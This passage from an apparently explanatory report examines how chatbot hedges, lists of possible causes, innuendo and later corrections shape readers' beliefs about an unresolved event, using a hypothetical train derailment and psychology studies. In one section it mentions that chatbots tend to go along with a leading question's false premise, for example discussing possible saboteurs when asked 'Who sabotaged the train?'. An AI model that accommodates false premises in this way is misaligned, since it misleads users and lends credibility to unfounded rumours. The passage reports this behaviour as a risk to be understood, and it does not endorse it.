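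One group saw only plain answers. In a second group, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". In a third, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong.

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Wish to use the system (1–5) |
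|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | n/a |
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |

First-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, compared with plain answers. Impersonal hedges showed differences in the same direction, but these were small enough to be chance. The two hedging groups did not differ reliably from each other in agreement or accuracy, so the results don't show that only first-person hedges work. People wanted to use the system less when its hedges were in the first person than when they were impersonal.

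The results for individual answers complicate the comparison further. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a clear drop. In the first-person group, agreement fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, a smaller drop that could be due to chance.

The first-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group still got 43.6% of the questions right, compared with about 33% in both the plain and impersonal groups. Impersonal hedges seem to have mainly affected the answers that contained them. This comparison was exploratory, so it only suggests an explanation.

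Participants' explanations fit the difference in wording. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group cited its limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often cited conflicting information or a hard question (51.5% against 41.3%). For the derailment, the second explanation is correct, since a better chatbot would not know the cause either.

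The gain in accuracy may not carry over to an unresolved event. The medical questions had answers that people could look for. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the unhedged ones. Someone searching for the cause of the derailment could learn at most that investigators haven't announced one. The hedge might still stop a reader from accepting the first explanation.

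### When a chatbot says it cannot tell

Kim and colleagues' system always suggested an answer, but readers often ask a chatbot whether a claim they have already seen is true. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) studied this situation in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, with 2,159 Americans and 40 real political headlines, half of them true. The researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each headline was likely to be true and sorted its replies into three verdicts.

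| Headlines | "True" | Unsure | "False" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Some participants judged whether the headlines were accurate, and others said whether they would share them. In the accuracy group, 241 people saw the headlines alone and 247 saw them with ChatGPT's replies underneath. The replies did not make people better at telling true headlines from false ones. When a reply wrongly labeled a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.75 percentage points. When a reply expressed uncertainty about a false headline, belief rose by 9.12 points. Willingness to share those false headlines rose by a similar amount.

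DeVerna and colleagues did not test why doubt had this effect, but the wording of the replies may be one reason. When unsure, ChatGPT often began with "It is possible that", repeated the claim and then said it had no information about whether the event had happened. A reader who had dismissed the headline might take "It is possible that somebody sabotaged the train" as mild support for the claim, although the same is true of almost any derailment.

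ChatGPT's other verdicts may also have changed how participants interpreted "unsure". It called 22 of the 40 headlines false, so participants could have assumed that a headline it didn't call false was probably true. That assumption would usually have been right, because 13 of the 15 headlines ChatGPT was unsure about were true. Nobody told participants this, but many people probably expect a fact checker to reject a false claim if it can. That reasoning fails two hours after the derailment, when a careful chatbot would have to say "I cannot tell" about the sabotage rumour whether or not it was true.

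The evidence for this effect is thin. It comes from two false headlines, and something peculiar to either could have caused the rise in belief. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 16.4 points. The researchers reported no significant change in belief for the 13 true headlines about which ChatGPT expressed uncertainty, although belief should have risen for those too if a chatbot's uncertainty always made claims more believable.

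The researchers also collected the chatbot's replies in March 2023, using a version that could not look up recent news. DeVerna told PsyPost, in *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, that it was "now outdated". A current chatbot could search for most of the 40 headlines and give a verdict. Search would not remove the doubt about the derailment, so how people react to "I cannot tell" still matters, although readers with more chatbot experience may react differently.

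Fact checks written by people worked much better, improving participants' ability to tell true headlines from false ones by about 18 percentage points, mainly by raising belief in the true ones. These fact checks commented on the publisher's reliability and opened with a clear verdict, such as "The above claim is False", which nobody can honestly give on the sabotage rumour yet.

In another version of the experiment, people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's replies. They were about 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they had opened the reply than when they had not, even though the reply correctly identified the headline as false. The replies probably did not cause this, because people may have opened them for headlines they already believed. People who choose to ask a chatbot about sabotage may likewise already suspect it.

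### Vague rumours

Hedging had the opposite effect in a study of rumours without a chatbot. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Li and Fu (2026) took five false claims about everyday life from a Chinese rumour-debunking website. Each claim originally named a source and gave exact numbers. The researchers wrote versions with a vague source ("some experts"), vague numbers ("several") or both, without changing the false claim itself. Each of 182 university students in China read one version of all five claims and judged whether they were true.

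| Source | Numbers | Judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Exact | 55.1% |
| Specific | Vague | 67.4% |
| Vague | Exact | 73.7% |
| Vague | Vague | 77.1% |

Both kinds of vagueness made students more likely to reject the claims. Neither had a clear direct effect on willingness to share them, although students were less willing to share a claim they had judged false.

The results also show that detail makes false claims more believable. Students accepted nearly half the false claims when they included a named source and exact numbers, so a precise rumour about loosened bolts could do more harm than "reports suggest tampering".

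It is less clear that vagueness helps people judge well, because all five claims were false and a student who distrusted every vague statement would have scored perfectly. True reports in the first hours after an accident are often vague too, and a reader with the same habit would reject "several passengers were hurt". The students, mostly young women studying English, also knew they were judging whether claims were true, which may have made them more alert than someone scrolling through the news.

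### What the hedge replaces

These experiments made different comparisons, which explains much of the apparent conflict over whether a hedge warns readers or makes a rumour more plausible. Kim and colleagues compared hedged answers with unhedged ones, Li and Fu compared vague claims with specific ones, and DeVerna and colleagues compared an unsure reply with no reply at all. A hedged claim could easily persuade readers less than a confident one but more than no claim at all.

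A simple model shows how. Suppose that readers move part of the way from their own belief to the probability that an answer conveys:

> belief after = belief before + *w* × (probability conveyed − belief before)

The weight *w* is 0 for a reader who ignores the answer and 1 for one who adopts it completely. In the invented example below, *w* is 0.5, "it may have been sabotage" conveys a 40% chance, and "it was sabotage" conveys 100%.

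| Belief in sabotage before | After the hedged answer | After the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 55% |
| 80% | 60% | 90% |

The hedged answer raises the first reader's belief in the rumour and lowers that of the second, who had already absorbed it from social media. Both end up less convinced than they would be after the plain answer. If the evidence supports a 10% chance, the first reader would have been better off not asking, while the second benefits from the hedge.

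Kim and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a hedged answer were right about half the time (52.0% with first-person hedges and 48.0% with impersonal ones). People who saw an unhedged answer were right 33.0% of the time, while those who saw no AI answer were right 64.7% of the time.

The model is crude, since a hedge may change *w* as well as the probability conveyed. A vague source probably works mainly by lowering *w*. "I cannot tell" conveys no particular probability, so readers must supply their own. Still, the evidence that hedged claims persuade less than confident ones is much stronger than the evidence that "unsure" makes false claims more believable, which comes from two headlines. Neither finding justifies adding a rumour to an answer and relying on "may" to make it harmless, because a reader who had never heard of the sabotage might begin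 to suspect it.

### The cost to trust

Companies might worry that users will stop trusting a chatbot that expresses uncertainty. The most thorough evidence on this comes from news and official statistics. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

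In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a single figure, some also saw a range, and others read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". All of them rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure | 4.52 | 4.55 |
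| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal statement of uncertainty | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal statement lowered trust in the number by a full point and trust in the writers by less. The range had no reliable effect on either. In the four online experiments combined, ranges slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Changing how much uncertainty the range or wording suggested had little effect, perhaps because people couldn't tell whether a given range was wide.

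The BBC test used a real article on unemployment in October 2019. Readers saw a rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate followed by "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 people who answered questions about it found the figure slightly less certain when it came with a range, but they did not trust the number, the statisticians or the journalist any less.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found a similar pattern with Covid-19 figures among 10,519 people in 12 countries. Giving a range reduced trust in the number slightly at most and did not affect trust in its source, while only saying that the number was uncertain could reduce trust in both.

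These results are more encouraging for an injury count than for the cause of a derailment. A chatbot can give an injury count as a range, such as "between 20 and 40 people are hurt," but it can't do the same for possible causes such as a broken rail or sabotage. It would have to express doubt about the cause in words, and readers in these experiments responded worse to words than to ranges. The comparison isn't exact, because the statements tested said only that a figure might be wrong. A statement such as "Investigators are still examining the track" also gives a reason for the doubt, and readers may accept that more easily.

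Some loss of trust is also appropriate. A reader who trusts an injury count less after learning that hospitals are still reporting understands the count better. A loss of trust in the chatbot itself is harder for a company. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants were less keen to use the system when it hedged in the first person, although they didn't rate it as less trustworthy. One complained that it was "very non-committal". A company that judged its chatbot by how much people wanted to use it would have a reason to remove these hedges, even though they had made people more accurate.

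### Hedges that go unnoticed

The shortest hedges caused no loss of trust, apparently because people barely noticed them. In 2020 experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, adding "estimated" to an unemployment figure or "around" to a migration figure did not make either figure seem less certain. On the BBC website, "estimated" again made no reliable difference. If readers treat "reportedly" the same way, "reportedly, someone sabotaged the track" will have almost the same effect as "someone sabotaged the track." This remains a guess, because the experiments tested words attached to numbers.

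Readers may also start to ignore longer hedges if a chatbot uses them all the time. A hedge is informative only if it appears more often on doubtful answers than on sound ones. Suppose a chatbot hedges 90% of its doubtful answers and 30% of its sound ones. Doubtful answers are then three times as likely to include a hedge, so the hedge is a useful warning. If the chatbot hedges 90% of both, the hedge doesn't help readers distinguish them, and readers lose nothing by skipping it. They would then probably skip it in an answer about the derailment too.

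A few of Kim and colleagues' participants already saw the hedges as a formality. One thought the system used them "to absolve it of responsibility" if it was wrong, and another thought they were a standard precaution for medical questions. Most took the hedges as a sign that the system had struggled with the question, but they had seen only eight answers in a session that typically lasted about 20 minutes. Someone who has read the same caveat under hundreds of chatbot answers may pay it much less attention.

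## What a list of possible explanations does to a reader's judgment

Chatbots often answer "why" questions with several causes, as in the hedged list about the derailment: a broken rail, excessive speed or, reportedly, sabotage. Such a list can mislead readers even though each cause is possible, because people judge a possibility partly by the alternatives they are shown.

Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. Several of their experiments used questions that nobody could answer at the time, so they resemble the case of an unresolved event more closely than most of the AI studies described so far. But the lists in these experiments did not come from chatbots, so applying the results to AI answers is an inference.

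### Support theory

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. The same person can therefore give different probabilities to two descriptions of the same thing. Each description has some *support*, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence that the person sees for it. If exactly one of two possibilities, A and B, is true, the judged probability of A is:

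> P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

A second rule concerns detail. Splitting a possibility into named parts, which psychologists call *unpacking*, generally raises its support. Judging each part separately and adding up the results raises the total further, or at least does not lower it:

> s(something else) ≤ s(broken rail or excessive speed or ...) ≤ s(broken rail) + s(excessive speed) + ...

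Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, suggest two reasons. Naming the parts can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked and make the ones they had thought of more prominent.

Suppose a reader wonders whether the derailment was sabotage or something else. In this invented example, sabotage has a support of 2 and "something else" has 6, so the reader puts the chance of sabotage at 2 / (2 + 6) = 25%. A chatbot then splits "something else" into a broken rail, excessive speed, a faulty wheel, an obstacle on the line and any other cause. The reader assigns these five options supports of 7, 4, 3, 2 and 2 when judging them one at a time, for a total of 18, but might assign them a support of 12 when judging them together.

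| Description of the alternative to sabotage | Support for the alternative | Judged chance of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| "Something else" | 6 | 25% |
| Named causes, judged together | 12 | 14% |
| Named causes, judged one at a time | 18 | 10% |

The reader has learned nothing new about this train, yet sabotage now seems much less likely. The effect also works in reverse. If the chatbot keeps "something else" as one item and splits sabotage into a loosened rail, a deliberate obstruction and a tampered signal, the support for sabotage might rise from 2 to 4. The reader would then put the chance of sabotage at 4 / (4 + 6) = 40%.

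Support theory predicts the direction of these changes but not which description is best. The last row of the table matches the 10% used in earlier examples only because the numbers were chosen to match. A list of 20 rare mechanical faults could lead a reader to underestimate the chance of sabotage.

### Causes missing from the list

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into categories, usually with a catch-all for everything else. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the classic experiments on how people read these diagrams in 1978, reprinted in a 2012 book as *Fault Trees*. When the researchers removed branches from a tree, people shown the shortened version assigned too little probability to the catch-all, which now covered everything that had been removed.

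Doctors make the same mistake with diagnoses. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of the doctors divided 100% probability among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

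"None of the above" on the short list covers the same conditions as the last four entries on the long one, so the two should have received the same total probability. The doctors gave "none of the above" 50% and the four entries 69%. Some of the missing probability went to gastroenteritis, which averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. Every doctor in the study would have known that appendicitis causes pain in that part of the body.

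The doctors gave too little probability to the catch-all category even though it was on the short list. A chatbot's list of three causes for the derailment often has no such category, so readers would have to think of it themselves before they could give it any probability. Most of them also know less about trains than doctors know about abdominal pain.

Another of the team's experiments most closely resembles a hedged chatbot answer. The researchers gave 148 medical students the case of a woman with a fever and headache who had been taking steroids for years. One version ended, "Obviously, many diagnoses are possible given this limited information, including sinusitis." The other named sinusitis and four more conditions, including an infection inside the skull and bleeding around the brain. Of the students who read the short version, 20% recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% of those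 who read the long one.

Both versions said that information was limited and many diagnoses were possible. That warning did not make up for leaving some diagnoses unnamed, which also changed what students would have done for the patient. If readers treat chatbots' lists the same way, "several causes are possible, including sabotage" would make sabotage look more likely than a fuller list would.

One objection is that people may reasonably take a hint from the wording. A doctor might think that nobody would ask about gastroenteritis unless it were a serious candidate. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such hints may contribute but argue that they cannot fully explain the effect. They asked one group of students for the chance that a heart attack patient would survive a hospital stay and another group for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%,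 so asking about an outcome did not inflate its estimated chance when there was only one alternative. But when 52 experienced physicians each judged one of four possible outcomes for the same patient, from death in hospital to surviving for more than ten years, the four averages added up to 164%.

The objection applies more strongly to chatbots. Someone who asks why the train derailed expects a list of causes that apply to this train, and may assume that sabotage is listed because somebody has found signs of it. The chatbot may have included it only because a rumour about it was in the search results, or because sabotage appears in general articles about derailments.

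### When investigators rule causes out

An undersized catch-all does more damage as an inquiry proceeds. Suppose the evidence two hours after the derailment supports a 45% chance of a broken rail, 25% for excessive speed, 10% for sabotage and 20% for some other cause. A week later, investigators report that the rail was sound and the speed was normal. If those findings have no bearing on the choice between the remaining two, the chance of sabotage becomes:

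> sabotage / (sabotage + some other cause) = 10 / (10 + 20) = 33%

The table compares this with two readers who began with too little probability on the catch-all and divided the rest among the named causes in the same proportions.

| Starting chance of some other cause | Starting chance of sabotage | Chance of sabotage after the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 12% | 70% |
| 0% | 13% | 100% |

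The three readers hardly differ on sabotage at the start. By the end, the third is certain of it, although nobody has found any sign of a saboteur. This reader reasoned correctly, but from a list with no catch-all entry. Such a list can therefore look harmless on the first day and lead to a premature conclusion a week later.

People who search for lost hikers and hunters face the same problem. In North America, search planners divide a map into segments, estimate the chance that the person is in each one, and reserve some probability for the "rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. As teams search the segments and find nobody, that probability grows. If it starts too low, the planners take longer to extend the search. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) cites earlier work which found that long delays in finding someone happened most often because the person had left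 the search area and the planners did not look beyond it soon enough.

Hill gave 32 experienced planners a fictional case about a missing deer hunter. Half considered five ways he could have left the search area, and their average estimate of the chance that he was outside it rose from 19% to 22%. The others considered five segments inside the area, and their average estimate of the chance that he was outside fell from 16% to 14%. The two changes differed reliably, but both were small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the possibility they had just broken down.

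This effect is much weaker than the one among the Stanford doctors. Hill's planners gave an estimate before unpacking anything and may have been reluctant to change it. If so, this suggests that a list most influences people who have not yet formed a view, such as someone who has just heard about the derailment.

### When every suspect looks guilty

The probabilities of competing explanations should add up to 100%. To test whether people's estimates do, Koehler and colleagues wrote two crime stories, each with four suspects, exactly one of whom was guilty. Sixty participants judged the chance that particular suspects were guilty, first from a brief outline and then after reading more about motives and alibis. Each participant judged only two suspects per story, so that nobody would feel obliged to make the four estimates total 100%.

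In an embezzlement case, participants' average estimates for the four suspects added up to 167% after the outline and 194% after the extra details. In a murder case, the total rose from 143% to 181%. The extra details made nearly all the suspects look more suspicious, and participants raised their estimates without allowing enough for how much the case against the other suspects had also strengthened.

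A chatbot could have this effect by adding a paragraph of background to each cause on its list. It might explain how rails crack in cold weather, how trains overturn on bends, and how easily a trespasser can reach the track. Each cause becomes easier to picture, so a reader might become surer of whichever one they have in mind, even though the background wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

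Koehler and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Robinson and Hastie in which participants usually changed their estimate of guilt only for the suspect that a clue pointed to. Their estimates for all the suspects added up to about 150% with no incriminating clues and about 430% with four. Similarly, if a later report mentions a hole in the fence beside the railway, a reader may start to think sabotage is more likely without thinking a broken rail is less likely.

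Naming the alternatives reduces the excess over 100% but does not remove it. In another of the team's experiments, participants judged how likely it was that a student was majoring in each of four social sciences. When the question offered one subject and "another social science", the totals for the four subjects ranged from 138% to 188%. When it named the other three subjects, the totals ranged from 127% to 159%.

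### Explaining a cause makes it more believable

People also become surer of a possibility after explaining how it could have happened. Koehler reviewed experiments on this effect in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that to explain something, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. As they do, they look for supporting facts, read ambiguous ones in its favour and neglect the alternatives. Some of the added confidence remains afterwards.

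*Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes an early experiment from 1977 in which participants read a psychiatric patient's case history and wrote an explanation of why the patient might later have done something, such as contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but still judged it more likely than did people who had not explained it. In a later experiment, participants who had explained a theory were still more confident in it a week afterwards.

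The participants in those studies wrote their own explanations, whereas a chatbot's user reads one. Reading may have less effect because it takes less effort, but Tešić and Hahn conclude from earlier research that giving people an explanation for something consistently makes them more confident in it. The risk is probably greatest when someone asks a follow-up question such as "How could somebody have sabotaged the track?" Even if the chatbot answers accurately and hedges every sentence, the reader will have spent several minutes treating sabotage as true.

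### Suspicion without an accusation

Listing sabotage as a possible explanation can create suspicion without accusing anyone, and so can a headline that asks "Was the train sabotaged?" In *Where Leading Questions Can Lead*, Swann, Giuliano and Wegner (1982) proposed that observers rely on the ordinary rules of conversation. People usually have a reason for asking a leading question, so observers infer that the questioner has evidence and treat the question itself as a sign that its suggestion is true.

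They also proposed that the answers can mislead observers, because people who answer leading questions try to cooperate with the questioner. Chatbots often do something similar when they accept a false premise. If someone posts the question "Who sabotaged the train?" on social media and a chatbot replies by discussing possible saboteurs, other readers may take both the question and the reply as evidence that sabotage occurred.

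News reports can have this effect without saying anything false. Lyons, Merola and Reifler of the University of Exeter tested about 1,000 people in January 2018, and *Innuendo and pointing suspicion in news coverage can fuel conspiracy theories* (2018) reports that implication alone significantly increased belief in false facts. *Innuendo alone can fuel conspiracy theories, research shows* (2018) adds that journalists can spread conspiracy theories unwittingly, for example by quoting people who question an institution's motives. A chatbot might do the same by reporting that "some residents have asked why the railway has released so little information", even if the quotation is accurate.

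Suggestions are harder to challenge than accusations because they contain no definite claim to check. They may also be harder to correct, according to research described in Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*. That research concerned claims known to be false, whereas nobody yet knows whether the sabotage rumour is false. But a suggestion adds no evidence either way, so any belief it creates is premature.

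### When alternatives reduce overconfidence

Lists can also protect readers. If explaining one possibility makes people too sure of it, explaining a second might undo the effect. Hirt and Markman tested this in three experiments.

In the first, 307 students read about two fire fighters, one successful and one not, whose records showed no link between success and willingness to take risks. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better fire fighters, why they might make worse ones, or why risk-taking might make no difference. All the students estimated the real relationship on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive). Those who had explained nothing averaged 8.2. Explaining only a positive link raised the average to 10.1, and explaining only a negative one lowered it to 5.9. Students who explained any two of the three possibilities averaged between 8.2 and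 8.9, not reliably different from those who had explained nothing.

The third experiment was closer to an unresolved event, because nobody could know the answer yet. In May and June 1993, during the baseball season, 115 people who followed the sport read about the seven teams in one division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Before giving their estimates, most of them explained how one or two of the teams might finish first.

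| Teams explained | Average estimate for the Expos |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then another team of the participant's choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

Explaining a plausible rival outcome removed most or all of the added confidence. Explaining a victory by the Marlins, a new team that hardly anyone expected to win, made no reliable difference. A reader who suspects sabotage should therefore benefit from considering a broken rail, but not a meteorite strike. A far-fetched alternative might even lead the reader to think that only sabotage could explain the accident.

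Explaining the plausible rivals also prompted people to consider teams they had not explained. Participants who explained the Cardinals or the Cubs did not rank those teams any higher than other participants did. But they ranked the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division and went on to win, about second on average, compared with about third among people who had explained only the Expos. A list with a few good alternatives might likewise lead a reader to think of causes that are not on it, which would partly make up for a missing catch-all.

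A second explanation can undo the effect of the first without making people accurate. Participants who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance in a division of seven teams, even though they ranked the team about third on average. That estimate was probably too high, and a second explanation only brought people back to it. A reader who had already picked up the sabotage rumour from social media might likewise return to an inflated belief.

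Knowledge also offered some protection. Among participants who explained only the Expos, those who knew more about baseball gave lower estimates. Few readers know as much about derailments as these participants knew about baseball, so a single explanation may sway them more. But participants in all three experiments had to write out each explanation, and someone who skims a chatbot's list may not think about the alternatives long enough to benefit from them.

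### Widening and narrowing a reader's view

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect of a list, like that of a hedge, depends on what the reader already believed. A list of ordinary faults should lower belief in sabotage among readers who have heard only the rumour, because it gives them specific alternatives in place of a vague "something else". The same list may raise that belief among readers who haven't heard the rumour. Before investigators have found anything, a list should help the first group consider more explanations without leading the second to a suspicion that the evidence does not support.

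A list of possible explanations needs a catch-all so that its probabilities can add up correctly, but the doctors' results suggest that "or some other cause" will get too little weight unless the list also names a few examples. Readers also need to know that nobody has established the cause. The catch-all doesn't tell them this, because it only adds one more possible explanation. A chatbot could list every cause of derailment ever recorded without saying that the cause of this one is unknown.

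A list also doesn't show how likely each explanation is. Readers with no other information might treat the entries as about equally likely, which would give sabotage a one-in-three chance on a list of three. The space each cause gets may change that impression. Support theory predicts that three sentences on different methods of sabotage and one on "technical faults" will make sabotage seem more likely, because only sabotage has been broken down into specific possibilities. A chatbot can easily produce this imbalance by accident, since the rumour may supply vivid detail when investigators have released none.

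The order of the explanations may matter less. In Hirt and Markman's first two experiments, when participants explained two possibilities before giving an estimate, it made no difference which they explained first. But someone who reads only the first paragraph of an answer is more like the participants who explained only the Expos, so the order could matter a great deal to that reader.

A chatbot should shorten its list of possible causes when evidence rules one out. If the train's data recorder shows a normal speed, the chatbot should remove excessive speed and spread its probability across all the remaining causes, including the catch-all. Repeating the original list would keep a discredited cause in view. But a chatbot can also remove too much. If it drops every cause that investigators have not yet mentioned, the most widely repeated rumour may be the only one left.

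## Why a first explanation survives its correction

Suppose the police announce, a week after the derailment, that they have found no sign of sabotage. A reader who had accepted a chatbot's early claim of sabotage may believe and remember the announcement, yet still think of a saboteur whenever the accident comes up. Psychologists call this the *continued influence effect*, in which retracted information continues to shape people's judgments. They have studied it for more than thirty years, mostly with invented news stories in which the first explanation comes from an official or a reporter. The idea that a chatbot's explanation lingers in the same way is an inference from their work.

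### The warehouse fire

The standard experiment comes from *Sources of the continued influence effect* by Johnson and Seifert (1994). *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* by Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) describes the experiment and reports an online rerun. Participants read 15 short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. Message 6 suggests that oil paint and gas cylinders carelessly stored in a closet contributed to the fire. In message 13, some participants learn that the closet was empty before the fire.

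Everyone then answers questions about the facts of the story and questions that require some reasoning, such as "What could have caused the explosions?" Researchers count how often people mention the paint or the gas.

Johnson and Seifert found that the correction did not significantly reduce these references. Connor Desai and Reimers ran four versions with between 75 and 166 people each, and the correction made a significant difference in two of them. In all four, people who had read the correction kept mentioning the paint and gas. Most of them could recall the correction when asked, so they had not missed it.

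This experiment resembles an unresolved event more closely than most research on AI answers does. Once the messages have ruled out the paint and gas, the reader has to reason about the fire without an established cause. The fire is fictional, though, and the story takes only a few minutes to read. Someone reading about a real derailment might believe the first explanation for months before an inquiry contradicts it.

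### Two accounts of the effect

Psychologists have two main explanations, and both could be partly right.

According to the *model-updating account*, people build a mental model of an event as they read about it, and the reported cause connects the model's parts. Removing that cause leaves a gap, which people find uncomfortable. They may prefer a complete model that is wrong to a correct one that is incomplete, so they revise it only partly. This account fits the finding that a retracted claim lingers more when it was central to explaining the event.

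On the *retrieval-failure account*, the problem arises later, when someone makes a judgment. Memory holds both the claim and its correction. The claim comes to mind automatically because it is familiar, but recalling the correction takes effort and sometimes fails. In support, researchers have found that the effect is stronger when the claim is more familiar and when people remember the correction less well.

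Connor Desai and Reimers found a result that the first account doesn't easily explain. One group read only the correction, which said that no paint or gas cylinders had been there. These people had no chance to build a picture around the false cause, but they still referred to it about as often as people who had read both the claim and the correction. Perhaps they searched their memory for anything that might start a fire, remembered the gas cylinders, and forgot that the correction had denied they were there.

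If that happened generally, even a careful answer could plant the sabotage rumour by saying that the police had ruled it out. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, tested this with 1,156 people in three experiments. In one of their stories, a football club drops its star player, and the chairman says the reason was not a failed drug test. Readers who saw only the denial relied on the drug-test idea no more than readers who saw neither the claim nor the denial, either straight away or a week later. The warehouse experiments had no such comparison group, so they cannot show how much the denial itself added.

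In one exception, Prike and colleagues deliberately chose stories that made readers doubt the correction, and found some mixed evidence that it backfired. Readers might similarly distrust a railway that denies sabotage before anyone has examined the track.

### Learning about the source too late

*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, September 2026) is the most direct test of the mental-picture idea. In the study, 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in its river. A man named in the report blames a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste. Later, another man explains that there is no evidence against the company, which complied with all standards.

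Each man was either a journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger with a record of misleading people. Half of the participants learned which he was just before reading his statement. The rest learned it after reading the statement and answering nine questions about how they understood the situation, such as what might happen next. Everyone then spent 45 minutes on other tasks before rating statements such as "The riverside pharmaceutical company should take responsibility for the incident".

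The table gives standardised effects on agreement with the original accusation, where 0 means no effect.

| When participants learned about the source | Effect of a credible accuser | Effect of a credible retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 0.35 | −0.32 |
| After answering questions about it | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Participants who knew about the sources in advance believed a journalist's accusation more than a blogger's and gave more weight to a journalist's retraction. Among those who found out afterwards, the sources' records made no detectable difference, even though they found out long before the final test. If people judged by looking up what they remembered, the late information should have had some effect. Hey and colleagues therefore conclude that failed retrieval cannot be the whole explanation.

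The mental picture was also only part of the explanation. Among people who knew about the sources in advance, the picture they formed before the retraction still predicted their final judgments about as well as the picture they formed after it. They seem to have kept the old picture alongside the new one.

This suggests that a warning at the end of a chatbot's answer may come too late. A reader who learns in the last line that the sabotage claim came from anonymous posts has already pictured a saboteur. The comparison is imperfect, because Hey and colleagues' participants answered nine questions about the accusation before they learned who made it. Someone who reaches the last line of an answer in 20 seconds may not have settled on an interpretation yet.

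The content of the last line also matters. "Nobody has confirmed this" is about the claim itself, so it is more like the retraction than like the note about the blogger. The retraction reduced agreement with the accusation on all nine questions. A late statement that the cause is unknown would therefore probably help, while a late note about a weak source might do very little.

Hey and colleagues also found that participants who knew nothing about the accuser except his name relied on his accusation as much as others relied on the journalist's. When a chatbot omits "a passenger told reporters", as in the summaries described earlier, readers may likewise treat the claim as if it came from a reliable source.

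### Causes that nobody stated

Readers of the warehouse story infer that paint and gas caused the fire, though none of the messages includes that claim. Rich and Zaragoza (2016), in *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, compared stories that only implied a cause with stories that stated one. Corrections were less effective when the cause was only implied. One possible reason is that readers who infer a cause themselves have no particular sentence in mind for the correction to cancel.

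A chatbot could create this problem by putting two true statements together, such as that the train derailed and that residents had reported trespassers on the line. If police later say the trespassers were children who had gone home hours before the derailment, the reader may still suspect that somebody interfered with the track.

Rich and Zaragoza's result does not directly apply to hedged answers like "It may have been sabotage," which name the cause openly but with less confidence. It applies better to answers that list suspicious circumstances instead of making an accusation, and to the innuendo discussed in the previous section.

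### Some retractions deserve doubt

Holding on to part of a retracted belief can be reasonable, because a retraction is one more report and may be less reliable than the first. Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen made this argument in 2020. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (Connor Desai and Reimers, 2022) summarises their argument that readers who get no explanation may be unsure whether the correction is any more valid than the original report, and so still give weight to what they read first.

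Probability theory shows how much weight would be right. Let *R* be how many times likelier the first report would be if sabotage had happened than if it had not. Let *C* be how many times likelier the retraction would be if sabotage had not happened than if it had. If the two sources are independent:

> odds after both = starting odds × R / C

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of sabotage, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then reads a report with *R* = 4. The odds become 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. How the reader should update after a retraction depends on the retraction itself.

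| Strength of the retraction (*C*) | Belief in sabotage afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 (weaker than the report) | 18% |
| 4 (equally strong) | 10% |
| 20 (much stronger) | 2% |

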